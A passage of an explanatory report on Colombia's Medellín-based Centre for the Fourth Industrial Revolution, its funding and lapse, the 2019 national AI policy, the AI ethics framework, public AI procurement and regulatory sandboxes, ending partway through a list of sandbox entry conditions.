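# Colombia's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and national AI policy

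## The Medellín centre: founding, funding, lapse and relaunch

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Colombia (C4IR.CO) was a technology policy centre that opened in 2019 in Medellín, Colombia's second city. It was meant to turn ideas from the World Economic Forum into Colombian policy and pilot projects. The Forum is a Geneva-based organisation that promotes cooperation between business and government and runs the Davos meeting. It uses "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to describe the changes that artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies bring to economies and societies. During the same period, Colombia adopted a national AI policy, wrote an AI ethics framework and tried new ways of buying and testing the technology. The centre contributed to some of this work, as did the Presidency, several ministries, the regulators and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America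 and the Caribbean. How much the centre contributed has to be assessed case by case, taking into account what it was, who funded it and how long it lasted.

### The network, the host and the CONPES document

The World Economic Forum opened its first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in March 2017, and centres in Japan and India soon followed. In the network these centres form, known as C4IR, governments, companies and civil society groups draft a rule or guide for a new technology, a government or company tries it out, and the network offers the tested version to others. The World Economic Forum (2019) cited as an early result a drone regulation that the network had helped Rwanda write and was then taking to other parts of Africa and Asia. The network cannot make rules itself, so its drafts take effect only where a government or company adopts them.

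An affiliate centre belongs to the network, but local partners host and pay for it, and the Forum does not run it. The partners pay the Forum a membership fee, which lets the centre join the Forum's projects, work with its staff and attend its meetings.

The centre's host in Medellín was Ruta N, a non-profit corporation that the city founded in 2009 with its utility company, Empresas Públicas de Medellín (EPM), and the telecommunications firm UNE. Ruta N carries out the city's plan for science, technology and innovation. Its income comes from city transfers, rent from its office buildings and contracts with other bodies. A 2012 city council decision reserves at least 7 per cent of the ordinary surpluses that EPM hands over each year for the innovation plan, but the city did not keep to it. Ruta N's *Retos de la Cuarta Revolución Industrial* (2019), a handover report for the next city administration,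 puts the shortfall between 2012 and 2018, before the centre opened, at 118,181 million Colombian pesos (COP).

The centre's policy work was meant for national government, which usually sets policy through CONPES documents, such as the 2019 national AI policy, CONPES 3975. These are named after the National Council for Economic and Social Policy, which approves them and is chaired by the president. A CONPES document assigns actions, deadlines and budgets to named state bodies. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts it and then tracks whether those bodies carry out their assigned actions. It is not a law. Congress does not vote on it, it puts no duties on companies or citizens, and the money still has to come through the annual budget. Anyone who helps to draft one can therefore influence what ministries plan to do, but cannot bind a company that sells or uses AI.

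### The founding agreement and its money

On 23 January 2019, at Davos, the Forum announced that Colombia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were launching the network's first affiliate centres. Ruta N later described the Colombian centre as the first affiliate and the fifth centre in the network, although the Forum had presented the three affiliates together. The Colombian centre was the network's first in Latin America and in the Spanish-speaking world. It opened in Medellín that spring, under President Iván Duque, to work on AI, the internet of things (sensors and machines that exchange data over a network) and blockchain (a shared record that no party can alter alone).

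The centre opened as a result of a deal between President Duque and Medellín's mayor, Federico Gutiérrez. The Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Tourism, the city and Ruta N turned the deal into a 42-month contract, running from 7 February 2019 to 7 August 2022, the day Duque left office.

The handover report lists two smaller contracts with national bodies in addition to the main agreement, one with iNNpulsa, the government's agency for enterprise and innovation, and one with the fund of the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC).

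| Contributor | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| City of Medellín | COP 9,528 million | Three years of fees for the Forum's network |
| National government, through the commerce ministry | About US$1 million a year, up to the amount of the city's contribution | Three years of operations |
| Ruta N | COP 1,469 million in kind | Premises and administrative, legal and accounting support |
| iNNpulsa | COP 500 million, with COP 355 million in kind from Ruta N | Operations, April 2019 to April 2020 |
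| MinTIC's fund | COP 1,000 million, with COP 200 million in kind from Ruta N | Groundwork for model projects in which companies use the three technologies, June to December 2019 |

At 2019 exchange rates, the city's contribution was worth a little under US$1 million a year. The plan therefore allocated about as much to the Forum's fees as to the Medellín team's work.

The city had set aside its three years of fees, but the commerce ministry had only promised to find the money for the national half of the plan. The contract figures suggest that little of that money had arrived. At the end of September 2019, Ruta N valued the main agreement at COP 12,397 million, including its own contribution in kind. Without that contribution, the sum exceeds the city's pledge by only about COP 1,400 million. If the excess was national money, national funding totalled about COP 2,900 million, including the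 cash from iNNpulsa and MinTIC's fund. That is close to the amount promised for one year, but more than half of it came through contracts of six and twelve months.

These figures also contradict a trade report that put public investment in the centre at US$1.1 billion. The main agreement was worth about US$3.8 million, and even if the national government had matched the city peso for peso, the three partners would have contributed little more than US$6 million. The reported figure is more than 170 times as large. The error may come from confusing millions with billions, since the national government promised about US$1 million a year.

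A strategic committee of nine steered the centre. Its members were:

- the commerce minister, the MinTIC minister and a delegate of the president
- the mayor of Medellín and the director of Ruta N
- two representatives of business and one of the universities
- one representative of the Forum

The ministers, the mayor and the director could send deputies. A second committee, which included the city's secretary for economic development, decided how to carry out the agreement. National government was well represented among the nine, which gave the centre direct access to two ministries and the Presidency. But the DNP, which writes CONPES documents, had no seat of its own. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), the authority for data protection, consumer protection and competition, also had no seat. Consumer groups, trade unions and human rights organisations had none either, although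 the Forum presents its network as a meeting place for civil society as well as business and government.

Ruta N also drew up a membership scheme under which companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and development agencies would pay an annual fee to join. Others could take part in single projects as observers or allies. In November 2019 Ruta N was still working on the legal side and presenting the scheme to companies, several of which had shown interest.

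By then the national funding was late. The handover report warned that the ministry had not settled the amounts or sources for 2020 and 2021, which put the team at risk. The staff were specialists whom Ruta N had found hard to recruit, and the report warned that they would probably leave if their jobs looked uncertain. It advised the next administration to settle the funding with the ministry before the year ended.

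### Staff and output, 2019 to 2021

Within seven months of that warning, the centre no longer had a dedicated director. In *Informe de Gestión*, the report he filed when he left as executive director of Ruta N in April 2021, Fernández Ledesma wrote that the director of operations, already responsible for all of Ruta N's programmes, had also been directing the centre since 26 June 2020. He gave no reason for the arrangement. Possible reasons include late national funding and the pandemic, which had strained Ruta N's finances.

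The centre's work in its first year was largely preparation and publicity. It started three projects with the Forum, on the public procurement of AI, on blockchain in public tenders and on smart cities. It commissioned or wrote reviews of trends, markets and regulation in its three technologies, and its staff spoke at more than 60 events. Its first pilot, as Ruta N described it, was a workshop held with the San Francisco centre on a Forum toolkit that helps company boards decide how to adopt AI. More than 35 people attended. The centre also contributed to the national government's blockchain principles and to the CONPES document on digital transformation and AI.

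In October 2019 the centre and Costa Rica signed an agreement of intent, under which the centre would support Costa Rica's digital transformation and both would explore joint projects in 5G, smart cities and AI. This was the first step in a plan to connect other countries and cities to Medellín. However, the accounts of the centre's work in 2020, in 2021 and in the second half of 2023 include no project with Costa Rica. The centre did gain a regional role through the Inter-American Development Bank, which made it the Andean hub of fAIrLAC, the bank's initiative for the fair and ethical use of AI.

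For 2020 Ruta N claimed a much longer list of results:

- **Six policy papers** for the commerce ministry and MinTIC, on subjects such as economic recovery, digital skills, data and connected devices in small firms, digital farming, and blockchain in supply chains.
- **Three implementation guides**, with three further tools, for choosing and using new technologies. Some dealt with farming: one concerned the efficient use of fertiliser on coffee, cocoa and avocado, another the economic value of farm data.
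- **Eighteen "projects, actions and initiatives"**, on topics that ranged from a market for data to gender neutrality in AI and productivity in small firms.

The chip maker Intel was the first private company to become a member of the centre, and worked with it on digital skills and small firms.

In the same report the mayor, by then Daniel Quintero, declared that the centre had met the goal for which it existed. The list does not establish this, because it covers what the centre delivered but not what the two ministries did with the six papers. The figure of eighteen combines projects with mere actions, so readers cannot tell from it how many things the centre carried through. Most of the named papers deal with economic recovery and productivity, as expected in the first year of the pandemic, and none has the regulation of AI as its declared subject.

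For 2021, Ruta N reported two agreements, both with national ministries. Under the first, with MinTIC, the centre ran Agro 4.0, a pilot that installed drones, connected sensors and AI on seven cocoa, coffee and avocado plantings to find out how farmers would benefit. Under the second, with the commerce ministry, it drafted guidelines for a data market, continued its work on gender neutrality and helped bring six Latin American cities into the G20 smart cities alliance, a Forum initiative. It was also part of the team that prepared the national data infrastructure plan. Two years after the warning about late money, the centre was still operating, mainly on commission from the national government.

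### How the first centre lapsed

The founding agreement expired on 7 August 2022, the day President Gustavo Petro took office. Castaño Pérez's *Informe de Gestión*, which covers his two years as head of Ruta N up to April 2023, still lists the post of centre director among the corporation's directorships. The centre is not among the urgent matters he leaves to his successor at the end of the report, although its agreement had expired.

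The fullest account of the decline is in *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (Vega Ordóñez, 2024), a report that Colombian law obliges outgoing officials to file. Humberto Vega Ordóñez was acting executive director of Ruta N from June to December 2023. He wrote that the centre was short of money and that Ruta N and the national government had failed to agree on paying the Forum's fee. The staff had shrunk to the director, Erez Zaionce, and one part-time administrative assistant. Vega Ordóñez kept the director's post to preserve the link with the Forum, which might bring in projects to sustain the centre.

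The director spent those months mostly trying to maintain the link with the Forum. He had negotiated a year of free membership and was trying to extend it to the end of 2023. He called the Forum's teams in Geneva and San Francisco every week. Other bodies paid for his travel. Colombia's agency for international cooperation financed a visit by two experts to the network's centre in South Africa in October, and the centre in the United Arab Emirates paid for him to attend the directors' meeting in Dubai in November. He prepared memoranda there with other centres, which the parties could sign once somebody had paid the fee.

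The centre's director negotiated with the Presidency, MinTIC and the science ministry, but ministers kept changing, and the talks restarted with each new cabinet.

In 2019 the city took on the fee and the national government the running costs. In 2023 Ruta N was asking the national government for the fee, and Vega Ordóñez does not explain why the city did not pay it again. City officials have since given an account that favours the present mayor, Gutiérrez. In 2025 the secretary for economic development wrote that Medellín "recovered" the centre when Gutiérrez returned to office in 2024, which implies that it was lost under his predecessor, Quintero. Vega Ordóñez, who served under Quintero, attributes the difficulty to the national government. Both had an interest in their version, and both may be partly right, since either government could have kept the membership by paying the fee.

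Neither Vega Ordóñez nor the Forum's announcement of the successor gives a date for the centre's closure. It seems more likely that the centre wound down gradually than that someone decided to close it. The contract expired in August 2022, the free membership lasted through part or all of 2023, and by September 2024 the Forum was welcoming Colombia "back" into the network. Formal membership must have ended in between. The centre had probably stopped doing policy work for ministries earlier, because by the second half of 2023 it had neither the staff nor the money for it.

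### The relaunch of 2024

Gutiérrez began his second term as mayor in January 2024. On 13 September, the World Economic Forum (2024) announced that it and the city would establish a new centre in October, again hosted by Ruta N. The announcement called it C4IR Colombia, but it now goes by C4IR Medellín. The first centre was based on an agreement between a president and a mayor, and the commerce ministry was a party to its contract. The new centre's founders are the Forum and the city, and no national ministry appears in the announcement. It therefore depends less on cabinet changes in Bogotá, but it also lacks the formal tie to national policy that the first centre had through its committee.

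The remit also changed. C4IR.CO worked on three technologies for Colombia and aimed to serve the wider region. The new centre is to develop AI strategies and solutions for cities. The Forum said only that it hoped the centre might also contribute to technological progress in Colombia and beyond. The Forum's announcement did not state the fee or the budget, so neither can be compared with the 2019 funding.

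C4IR Medellin's *Articulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the relaunched centre's first full year. The centre is the only Latin American member of a network of 22. In a signed statement in the report, María Fernanda Galeano Rojo, the city's secretary for economic development, wrongly dates the first centre to 2016. The network began only in 2017, the Forum announced the Colombian centre in January 2019, and the founding agreement took effect the next month. The error may come from the start of Gutiérrez's first term in 2016.

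The centre divides its work into three streams, with AI as the common thread:

- **Education.** The centre and Google trained residents in generative AI and cloud computing; the report speaks of "thousands" of people without an exact count. A school project called EstudIA taught more than 1,000 pupils in the last three grades of four public secondary schools to build chatbots, analyse data and develop websites.
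- **GovTech**, the use of digital technology in public administration. The centre joined the Forum's GovTech network and made alliances with the centres in Berlin, Kyiv and Malaysia, from which the city hopes to learn how to design and carry out projects faster. The Forum also included three of the city's projects in its online collection of good practice.
- **Urban transformation.** The Forum and the Davos Baukultur Alliance, which promotes quality in the built environment, chose Medellín as one of six cities for a year of mutual learning about urban policy.

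The centre also helped two companies, Argos and Corona, to a place in a Forum programme that singles out strong uses of AI.

Many of these results are recognitions, mostly from the Forum, the centre's own founder and partner. They show that the city is active in the network, but they are weak evidence of better services or rules. The training has a clearer benefit for those who took part, though the report gives the number of participants but not how they later used their skills. The new centre works for Medellín's schools, companies and city hall departments, and nothing in its list of achievements for the year resembles the papers that C4IR.CO wrote for the commerce ministry and MinTIC in 2020.

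## The 2019 national AI policy and the ethics framework

The government approved a national AI policy, CONPES 3975, on 8 November 2019, about half a year after C4IR.CO opened. The DNP, MinTIC and the Presidency drafted it. One of its actions led to the *Marco Ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (the Ethics Framework), a non-binding guide that the Presidency issued in final form in 2021. Ruta N counts the policy among the centre's achievements, a claim that can be partly checked against the policy's text.

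### Diagnosis, actions and money

Most of the policy concerns digital technology in general. CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) begins its diagnosis with Colombia's decline in international rankings. The country fell from 49th place in 2014 to 58th of 63 in 2019 in an index of digital competitiveness, and from 31st in 2010 to 61st in 2018 in the United Nations index of electronic government. The policy attributes this to obstacles to the adoption of technology, weak innovation, a shortage of skilled people and a lack of preparation for AI, and sets an objective for each. It cites a 2017 survey of 3,011 companies, in which two-thirds had nobody in charge of information technology and 88 per cent did not use AI.

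The drafters gave less evidence for the AI objective. They cited an estimate that AI could bring growth of at least 4.5 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, but did not state how much of that growth would have happened anyway. An automation readiness index by The Economist and the engineering company ABB ranked Colombia 19th of 25 countries. Colombia had endorsed the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in May 2019, but had not yet put them into practice. The drafters worried mainly about workers in routine jobs and the country's place in the world economy. They acknowledged that AI could deepen inequality, but their diagnosis does not describe any AI system then in use in Colombia.

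Twenty actions come under the main AI heading. MinTIC leads six of them, the DNP four, and the Presidency and the state science agency, Colciencias, three each. Thirteen of the twenty were due by the end of 2020. The table shows some of the actions most relevant to how Colombia would govern AI.

| Action | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics framework for AI | MinTIC and the Presidency | November 2020 |
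| Standards for inclusive AI systems | MinTIC, with the Presidency | December 2021 |
| Help for regulators that want to set up sandboxes (supervised trials) | Presidency | December 2022 |
| AI trials in public services and decisions | MinTIC, with the Presidency | December 2022 |
| Study of AI's effects on jobs | Labour ministry | December 2020 |
| Report on rules that affect the AI market | DNP | December 2020 |
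| Guidelines for shared data schemes | MinTIC, with the SIC | December 2020 |

The whole policy was expected to cost COP 121,619 million, about US$37 million at 2019 exchange rates, with no separate figure for AI. The education ministry and MinTIC account for 79 per cent of the total. The lines for Colciencias and the commerce ministry are blank, although Colciencias had to open a permanent funding line for AI research and the commerce ministry had to plan the centre's role in policy. Both may have intended to use existing funds. CONPES (2025) credited the country with progress since 2019 when it issued the successor policy, CONPES 4144.

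### The fourteen AI principles

The policy also contains fourteen principles for the development of AI in Colombia, which fall roughly into five groups:

- **The market:** create a Colombian AI market, favour innovations that open new markets, use the AI market to promote equity and inclusion, and involve universities in building it.
- **Regulation:** base rules on evidence and measure their impact, experiment with new forms of regulation, and make credible commitments that rest on consensus.
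- **Data, skills and work:** make data easy to obtain, experiment with talent policies, attract foreign experts, and base policy on the future of work on evidence.
- **The state and the outside world:** make the state a facilitator and a user of AI, and keep up access to international knowledge.
- **Ethics and security:** address fairness, freedom, discrimination, transparency, privacy and human rights.

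The order and wording of the principles favour growth. The third principle requires any regulation that affects AI development to be supported by evidence that the state needs to intervene, but no principle requires companies or public bodies to provide comparable evidence before deploying a system. The ethics principle provides for discussion with companies, scientists and academics but does not mention civil society organisations.

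### The centre's place in the policy

According to Ruta N, the centre helped develop principles at the national government's request, using material from its own team and the Forum's experts. Ruta N lists CONPES 3975 under that heading but does not say what the centre supplied. The wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the centre contributed to the fourteen principles rather than to the budget or the division of tasks.

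The policy text neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Its title page names only the DNP, MinTIC and the Presidency, and its bibliography lists no publication by the centre. The drafters took their account of the Fourth Industrial Revolution from a book by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and used two Forum indices in the diagnosis, but they could have read these sources without the centre's help.

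The centre itself appears in three of the policy's actions, each of which concerns its future work:

- The commerce ministry had until December 2019 to write a plan for establishing the centre as a promoter of public policy.
- The Presidency, with the government's delegates on the centre's strategic committee, had to carry out such a plan between January 2020 and May 2021. Under it, the centre would lead the collection of evidence for AI policies and standards and develop ways to measure the impact of AI systems in Colombia.
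- The Presidency had to arrange for an international council of experts within the centre by October 2020. The strategic committee would choose the members from a list of candidates, and the council would advise the government on policy and on standards abroad.

CONPES thus gave the centre an advisory role with no decision-making power. Collecting evidence was the most substantial of its three tasks, because the third principle made regulation depend on evidence. But the centre lost its dedicated director early in the period set for that work.

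The Duque government sought outside advice on AI through an expert mission and a task force. In a report for Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) noted that international rankings credited Colombia with creating groups of international experts. CONPES 3975 had envisaged its council sitting within the centre, but the creation of these groups does not show that they sat there.

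### From CAF's draft to the Presidency's text

CONPES had required the ethics framework to deal separately with data, algorithms and the conduct of the people who build and use AI. MinTIC and the Presidency had to plan working groups with scientists and academics and seek consensus between sectors. Each principle had to come with specific mechanisms that users would have to apply.

CAF commissioned the draft for the Presidency's office for economic affairs and digital transformation. In August 2020 CAF's consultant Guío Español (2020) presented ten principles for national discussion in *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, with a note that they did not represent the official views of CAF or the government. He drew on a survey of AI principles from around the world by the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society where he was an affiliate.

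He argued that ethics should come before regulation because an ethical guide disrupts innovation less than a law and gives the state time to collect evidence that might later justify binding rules. He expected the principles to become the foundation of future regulation. He also limited the draft to existing technology, such as machine learning, and excluded conscious machines, which he considered fiction.

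Two of his examples came from South America. In the Argentine province of Salta, the government and Microsoft used data on 200,000 people from vulnerable communities to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. Activists objected that the project invaded privacy and did not address the causes of these problems. Uruguay's interior ministry bought the crime prediction program PredPol and dropped it within three years in favour of its own statistical tools. Guío Español went further on facial recognition, calling for a halt to its use in sensitive public and social settings, though none of his ten principles includes such a halt.

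The Presidency published the final version of the framework in 2021, after the November 2020 deadline. Guío, Elena Tamayo and two others wrote it. In *The Colombian case*, Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio count nine principles and eight tools in the framework. The draft had ten principles, and the final version probably merged transparency and explanation, which Guío had already described as closely related.

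CAF and the Presidency clearly led the work on the framework, but the centre's part in it is uncertain. The draft's acknowledgements name CAF, the Presidency, a supervisor and three reviewers, but not the centre. The centre may have contributed through CAF, which in 2019 had invited it to join two projects, one on methods for valuing data and one on national AI policies in the region. The centre also worked on gender neutrality in AI in 2020 and 2021, and the draft recommends systems without a gender, so that designers stop presenting women as assistants who serve consumers. Neither the invitation nor the shared subject is evidence that the centre helped write the framework.

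### Consultation

Colombian authorities have a general duty to consult the public on draft rules. A 2017 government guide, which the DNP helped to write, divides consultation into three phases. Officials first define the problem, identify the groups with an interest in it and plan the process. They then publish the material and encourage people to take part. Finally, they analyse the contributions, publish them and respond. The guide was written in response to earlier consultations in which participation meant little more than sending written comments by a deadline.

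Camacho Gutiérrez found the same problem in the consultations on Colombia's AI documents. Officials had not adopted the available methods, and the process rarely went beyond a call for written comments. Some people who had taken part, or tried to, said the process discouraged them from trying again. The government's account of participation was entirely favourable. Her evidence includes the impressions of people with an interest in the outcome, but her criticism is stronger because she also compared the consultations with the state's own guidance.

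### The principles and tools in a worked example

Suppose that a city trains a model on old welfare records to rank households for a cash benefit. The ten principles in Guío's draft would require roughly the following:

| Principle | What the city would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose the data sources, selection criteria, accuracy and error rates |
| Explanation | Put this information in terms that applicants can understand |
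| Privacy | Obtain consent for personal data unless the law provides an exception, and let households correct mistakes |
| Human control | Use the ranking as advice and leave the decision to an official |
| Security | Protect the data from leaks and tampering, and assess the harm that errors could cause |
| Responsibility | Answer for damage jointly with the model's designers and developers |
| Non-discrimination | Compare errors by sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation |
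| Inclusion | Use representative data and involve marginalised groups in design and evaluation |
| Rights of children and adolescents | Use children's data only where this serves their best interests |
| Social benefit | Show a clear and identifiable benefit to society |

The tools are meant to turn these demands into practical tasks. Before training the model, the city would clean its records, for example by removing duplicates and looking for groups that past officials had overlooked. It would then assess the model and have it audited. If the audit found that the model missed 5 per cent of eligible households headed by men and 12 per cent of those headed by women, the city would have to correct the difference and consider withdrawing the model at once if the discrimination persisted. The principle sets no threshold, so the city would decide when a difference became unacceptable.

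After launch, the city would enter the model in a national algorithm registry, along with the steps it had taken to follow the principles. Muñoz and colleagues trace this idea to registries in Amsterdam and Helsinki. The final framework also recommends continuous monitoring and ethics education for everyone involved in building and using algorithms.

The example shows some difficulties in the draft. Under the privacy principle, an algorithm should not base its decisions on personal characteristics from someone's private life, but a benefit for poor households must consider income and perhaps illness or disability. Liability is also unclear. The general rule makes designers, developers and users jointly responsible unless one of them is clearly at fault, while a more detailed passage makes the user responsible for results once the system is operating. A family that the model wrongly excluded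 could not tell from these rules whether the software company owed it anything. And because Guío Español counts lower costs as a social benefit, the city could meet the last principle just by spending less on staff.

The city would not have to use all the tools either, because the draft lets each organisation choose those that suit it. The draft also does not name the people or bodies responsible for applying them. It therefore falls short of CONPES 3975, which called for specific mechanisms that users would have to implement for every principle.

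### The dispute over non-binding rules

*The Colombian case* is by three people who were close to the policy. Guío and Tamayo helped write the framework, and Víctor Muñoz was one of the reviewers of the draft. The paper defends the framework as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. It argues that soft law is simpler to adopt than legislation and easier to change when the technology changes, and that companies are less afraid to use AI when they do not face sanctions. It also argues that private bodies may come to trust the guide if public ones follow it first. The paper treats ethics as a middle layer of governance, after technical standards and data rules and before legislation.

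They combine this with collaborative governance, in which public bodies and private parties, including non-governmental organisations, decide together on both the goals and the means. Because companies know more about AI than officials do, and the technology changes faster than the law, cooperation should make rules better informed, quicker and more legitimate. Karisma's findings weaken this argument, because participation adds little legitimacy to a process when interested groups feel excluded from it.

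The defenders acknowledge that ethics codes are weak. They cite a study by the Association for Computing Machinery that found no evidence that such codes influence software developers' decisions. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which organisations adopt principles but continue unethical uses of AI. They respond that Colombia's framework has practical tools, which they say no other policy document in Latin America offered at the time, but these tools are optional. The lack of sanctions makes companies less nervous, but it also allows a city or company to ignore an audit without breaking the framework's rules. The registry's completeness depends on what public bodies report. The critics have the stronger argument on compliance, though the defenders have a stronger case on timing, since a guide could appear within two years of the policy and a law might have taken longer.

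Part of Camacho Gutiérrez's criticism was that the executive had issued AI texts that belonged to no recognised type of regulation, and that their legal effects needed discussion. She called for more openness about each text's aims and legal status, and for evidence that it met a Colombian need. The call for evidence matches the government's own third principle, which requires evidence before regulation. That requirement should arguably also apply to soft law if it is meant to shape how people use AI.

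To spread the framework's ideas, the government issued a presidential directive in 2021 instructing national executive bodies to document decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in their AI projects. The directive carried more weight than a voluntary guide, but it applied to the national executive, not to companies or the city in the example. Muñoz and colleagues themselves concluded that Colombia needed to go further in putting ethical AI into practice. Under a later administration, the Presidencia de la República issued a separate guide for public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA*. These documents are evidence that the Presidency promoted ethical principles, but proof that public bodies applied the framework would have to come from the systems themselves, such as a published audit or a model that an agency changed or withdrew because of what it found.

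## Pilots in procurement, regulatory sandboxes and data sharing

While the Presidency was preparing the Ethics Framework, the government and the centre worked on practical problems that ethical principles could not settle: how public bodies should buy AI, how regulators could examine a system before its launch, and on what terms organisations could share or sell data.

### Buying AI for the public sector

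A public body can buy laptops by specifying the product, comparing prices and checking the delivery, but AI is harder to buy this way. An AI system's accuracy depends partly on data the buyer supplies, the system can make more mistakes about some groups of people than others, and its performance can decline after delivery.

In 2020 the Forum published *AI Procurement in a Box*, a toolkit for officials who buy AI systems. The toolkit has ten basic guidelines that help governments work out what technology they need and what risks the purchase carries, according to *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda et al., 2026), a study for the national purchasing agency Colombia Compra Eficiente. The Forum drew on pilots in the United Kingdom and workshops in Bahrain, India and the United Arab Emirates.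 It wanted governments to build the guidelines into their own purchasing procedures, partly so that more suppliers could compete.

The British government issued its own non-binding guidelines in the same year. The questions in the table come from the British guidelines, not the Forum's, but they concern the same kind of purchase.

| Stage | What the buyer should ask |
|---|---|
| Before the tender | Do we have suitable data and the right to use them? What is the public benefit, and what are the risks of bias or security failures? What can suppliers offer? |
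| Tender documents | Have we described the problem and left the solution open? Can new suppliers compete? Do the terms require transparency and prevent dependence on one supplier? |
| Choice of supplier | Can the supplier measure bias and explain how the model works? Can others audit it? Will support continue? |
| After the award | Does the system still perform well, and how does it affect users? Have we trained the staff? What happens to the data and the model when the contract ends? |

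Suppose a public hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. It would first check whether its records are complete and whether it may use them for this purpose. The tender would describe the problem but not specify a type of model, and bidders would explain how they planned to compare errors between groups of patients. The hospital would repeat that comparison after launch, and the contract would say who kept the data and the model if the supplier left.

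In November 2019, Ruta N listed AI procurement among the projects the centre was carrying out with the Forum. The aim was to produce guidelines to help the public sector buy AI responsibly, transparently and effectively. Ruta N did not report any results at the time.

Probably no Colombian agency went on to buy a system under the Forum's guidelines. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues were reviewing this market and gave the Medellín centre its own entry, so they had good reason to mention such a purchase. The entry covers the centre's mission and its three technologies but names no procurement pilot. This is not conclusive, because the entry cites only the centre's website and describes the first centre as if it were still operating.

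The same study describes two pilots by the network's centre in Brazil. The São Paulo metro applied the guidelines to the purchase of a model that predicts which stretches of track need maintenance. It used Brazilian rules on buying innovation, gave potential suppliers details of the project, and assessed the model's risks and how to reduce them. The Hospital das Clínicas, also in São Paulo, had more than 60 separate systems and protocols, so it concentrated on connecting its data and training its staff, and ended with a plan for adopting AI. A purchasing guide is of limited use to an organisation whose data are not ready, and unready data may have been an obstacle in Colombia too.

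### What Colombian agencies bought

Colombian agencies bought AI during these years, but mostly without open competition. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues drew on a search of the state's electronic procurement system for terms such as machine learning, data mining and chatbots. The search found 54 contracts directly associated with AI between 2020 and 2025, worth COP 67,149 million (about US$16 million) in total. The yearly figures in the study's chart add up to slightly less, COP 66,861 million, apparently because two of them were miscopied into a table.

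Spending rose unevenly, from about COP 2,500 million in 2020 to COP 19,700 million in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from just seven contracts. Bogotá, where most national bodies have their headquarters, accounts for 79 per cent of the six-year total. Antioquia, the department around Medellín, is second with 15 per cent. Its share does not show that the centre encouraged any of the purchases.

| Method of award | Value (COP million) | Share of total |
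|---|---|---|
| Direct award | 31,960 | 47.8% |
| Special regime, for bodies with their own purchasing rules | 16,730 | 25.0% |
| Direct award after inviting offers | 7,010 | 10.5% |
| Reverse auction, in which bidders lower their prices | 6,950 | 10.4% |
| Shortened selection for smaller contracts | 3,260 | 4.9% |
| Open competition on merit | 608 | 0.9% |

Eleven of the contracts, a fifth of the total, were awarded directly and accounted for almost half of the money. Public tender is the general rule in Colombian procurement law, but it played no significant part. The study attributes this to a lack of specific legal guidance, but also suggests that few suppliers have the necessary skills. The contract data do not distinguish between these explanations. If the main obstacle is a shortage of suppliers, better guidelines alone will not increase competition much.

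The state also spent far more on AI specialists than on AI systems. The study identified 1,130 contracts for AI-related professional services, worth COP 764,000 million, or 92 per cent of all the AI spending it found. Guidelines for buying AI systems would have covered little of this spending. The figures are approximate because a keyword search can include contracts only loosely related to AI and miss those that do not name it.

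CONPES 4144, the 2025 national AI policy, made Colombia Compra Eficiente responsible for legal guidelines on buying technology that includes AI, and the study is preparatory work for them. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues recommend that the guidelines cover the method of award, the type of contract, the criteria for comparing bids, and clauses on audits, data protection and intellectual property. They single out the European Union as a foreign model. In 2025 the European Commission published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest.

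The national purchasing agency was therefore still preparing guidelines more than six years after the centre took up the same task, and nothing the centre drafted became the national standard.

### Blockchain in tenders and the toolkit for boards

The centre's blockchain project with the Forum aimed to make public tenders more transparent and combat corruption. A blockchain could reveal, for example, whether an official had changed a bid after the deadline, but not whether the bidders had made a deal beforehand. There would also be no bids to protect when an agency awarded a contract directly to one supplier. The project's reach would have been limited too, because only about 40 per cent of the value of Colombian public procurement passes through electronic platforms, according to Colombia Compra Eficiente. Ruta N reported in 2019 that the project was under way, but not that any tender had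 used the technology.

The AI toolkit for company boards reached an audience sooner, through a workshop the centre held in 2019 alongside an event called Innovation Land. People from public and private organisations attended, and Ruta N reported no other result. A fuller test would have followed a board as it used the toolkit to make a decision.

### Sandboxes and the government's design paper

A regulatory sandbox can work in two ways. In one, the regulator suspends a rule for a limited time. A city might let a company test delivery robots on a few pavements where the traffic code normally bans them, and then decide whether to change the code. In the other, every rule stays in force, and the regulator only advises on what the law requires while the company develops its product.

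CONPES 3975 had asked the Presidency to help regulators that wanted to set up sandboxes. Colombia also produced a conceptual model for designing AI sandboxes, which Muñoz and colleagues present as a way to put ethical principles into practice. They argue that a sandbox exposes a system's risks early and under supervision, so the company and the government can respond before the system reaches the wider public.

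Their Colombian example comes from finance. They write that a sandbox under the model allowed financial institutions to test deposits and withdrawals through cryptocurrency exchanges. They credit it with helping the sector understand the benefits and risks of these transactions, but their source is Colombia Fintech, the industry's own association. The trial also concerned payments, so it provides little evidence of how well the model suits AI.

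They point to Norway, whose data protection authority was setting up a sandbox with free guidance for companies and public bodies that develop AI. Colombia's SIC chose a similar approach.

### The SIC's privacy sandbox

The SIC's project dealt with privacy by design and by default. Privacy by design means developers build data protection into a system from the start. Privacy by default means the most protective settings apply unless the user changes them. An online shop that followed both would decide whether its recommendation model needed customers' names before collecting any data, and would leave optional tracking off until a customer turned it on.

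Colombia's general data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, does not include this principle, according to the SIC's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021). The authority published a first draft of its plan for comment on 4 November 2020. The English version, the SIC's *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in AI projects* (2021), sets these conditions for entry:

- The project had to use AI and focus on e-commerce, advertising or marketing.
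- It had to involve the processing of personal data.
- It had to be at the design stage, before any processing of personal data had begun.

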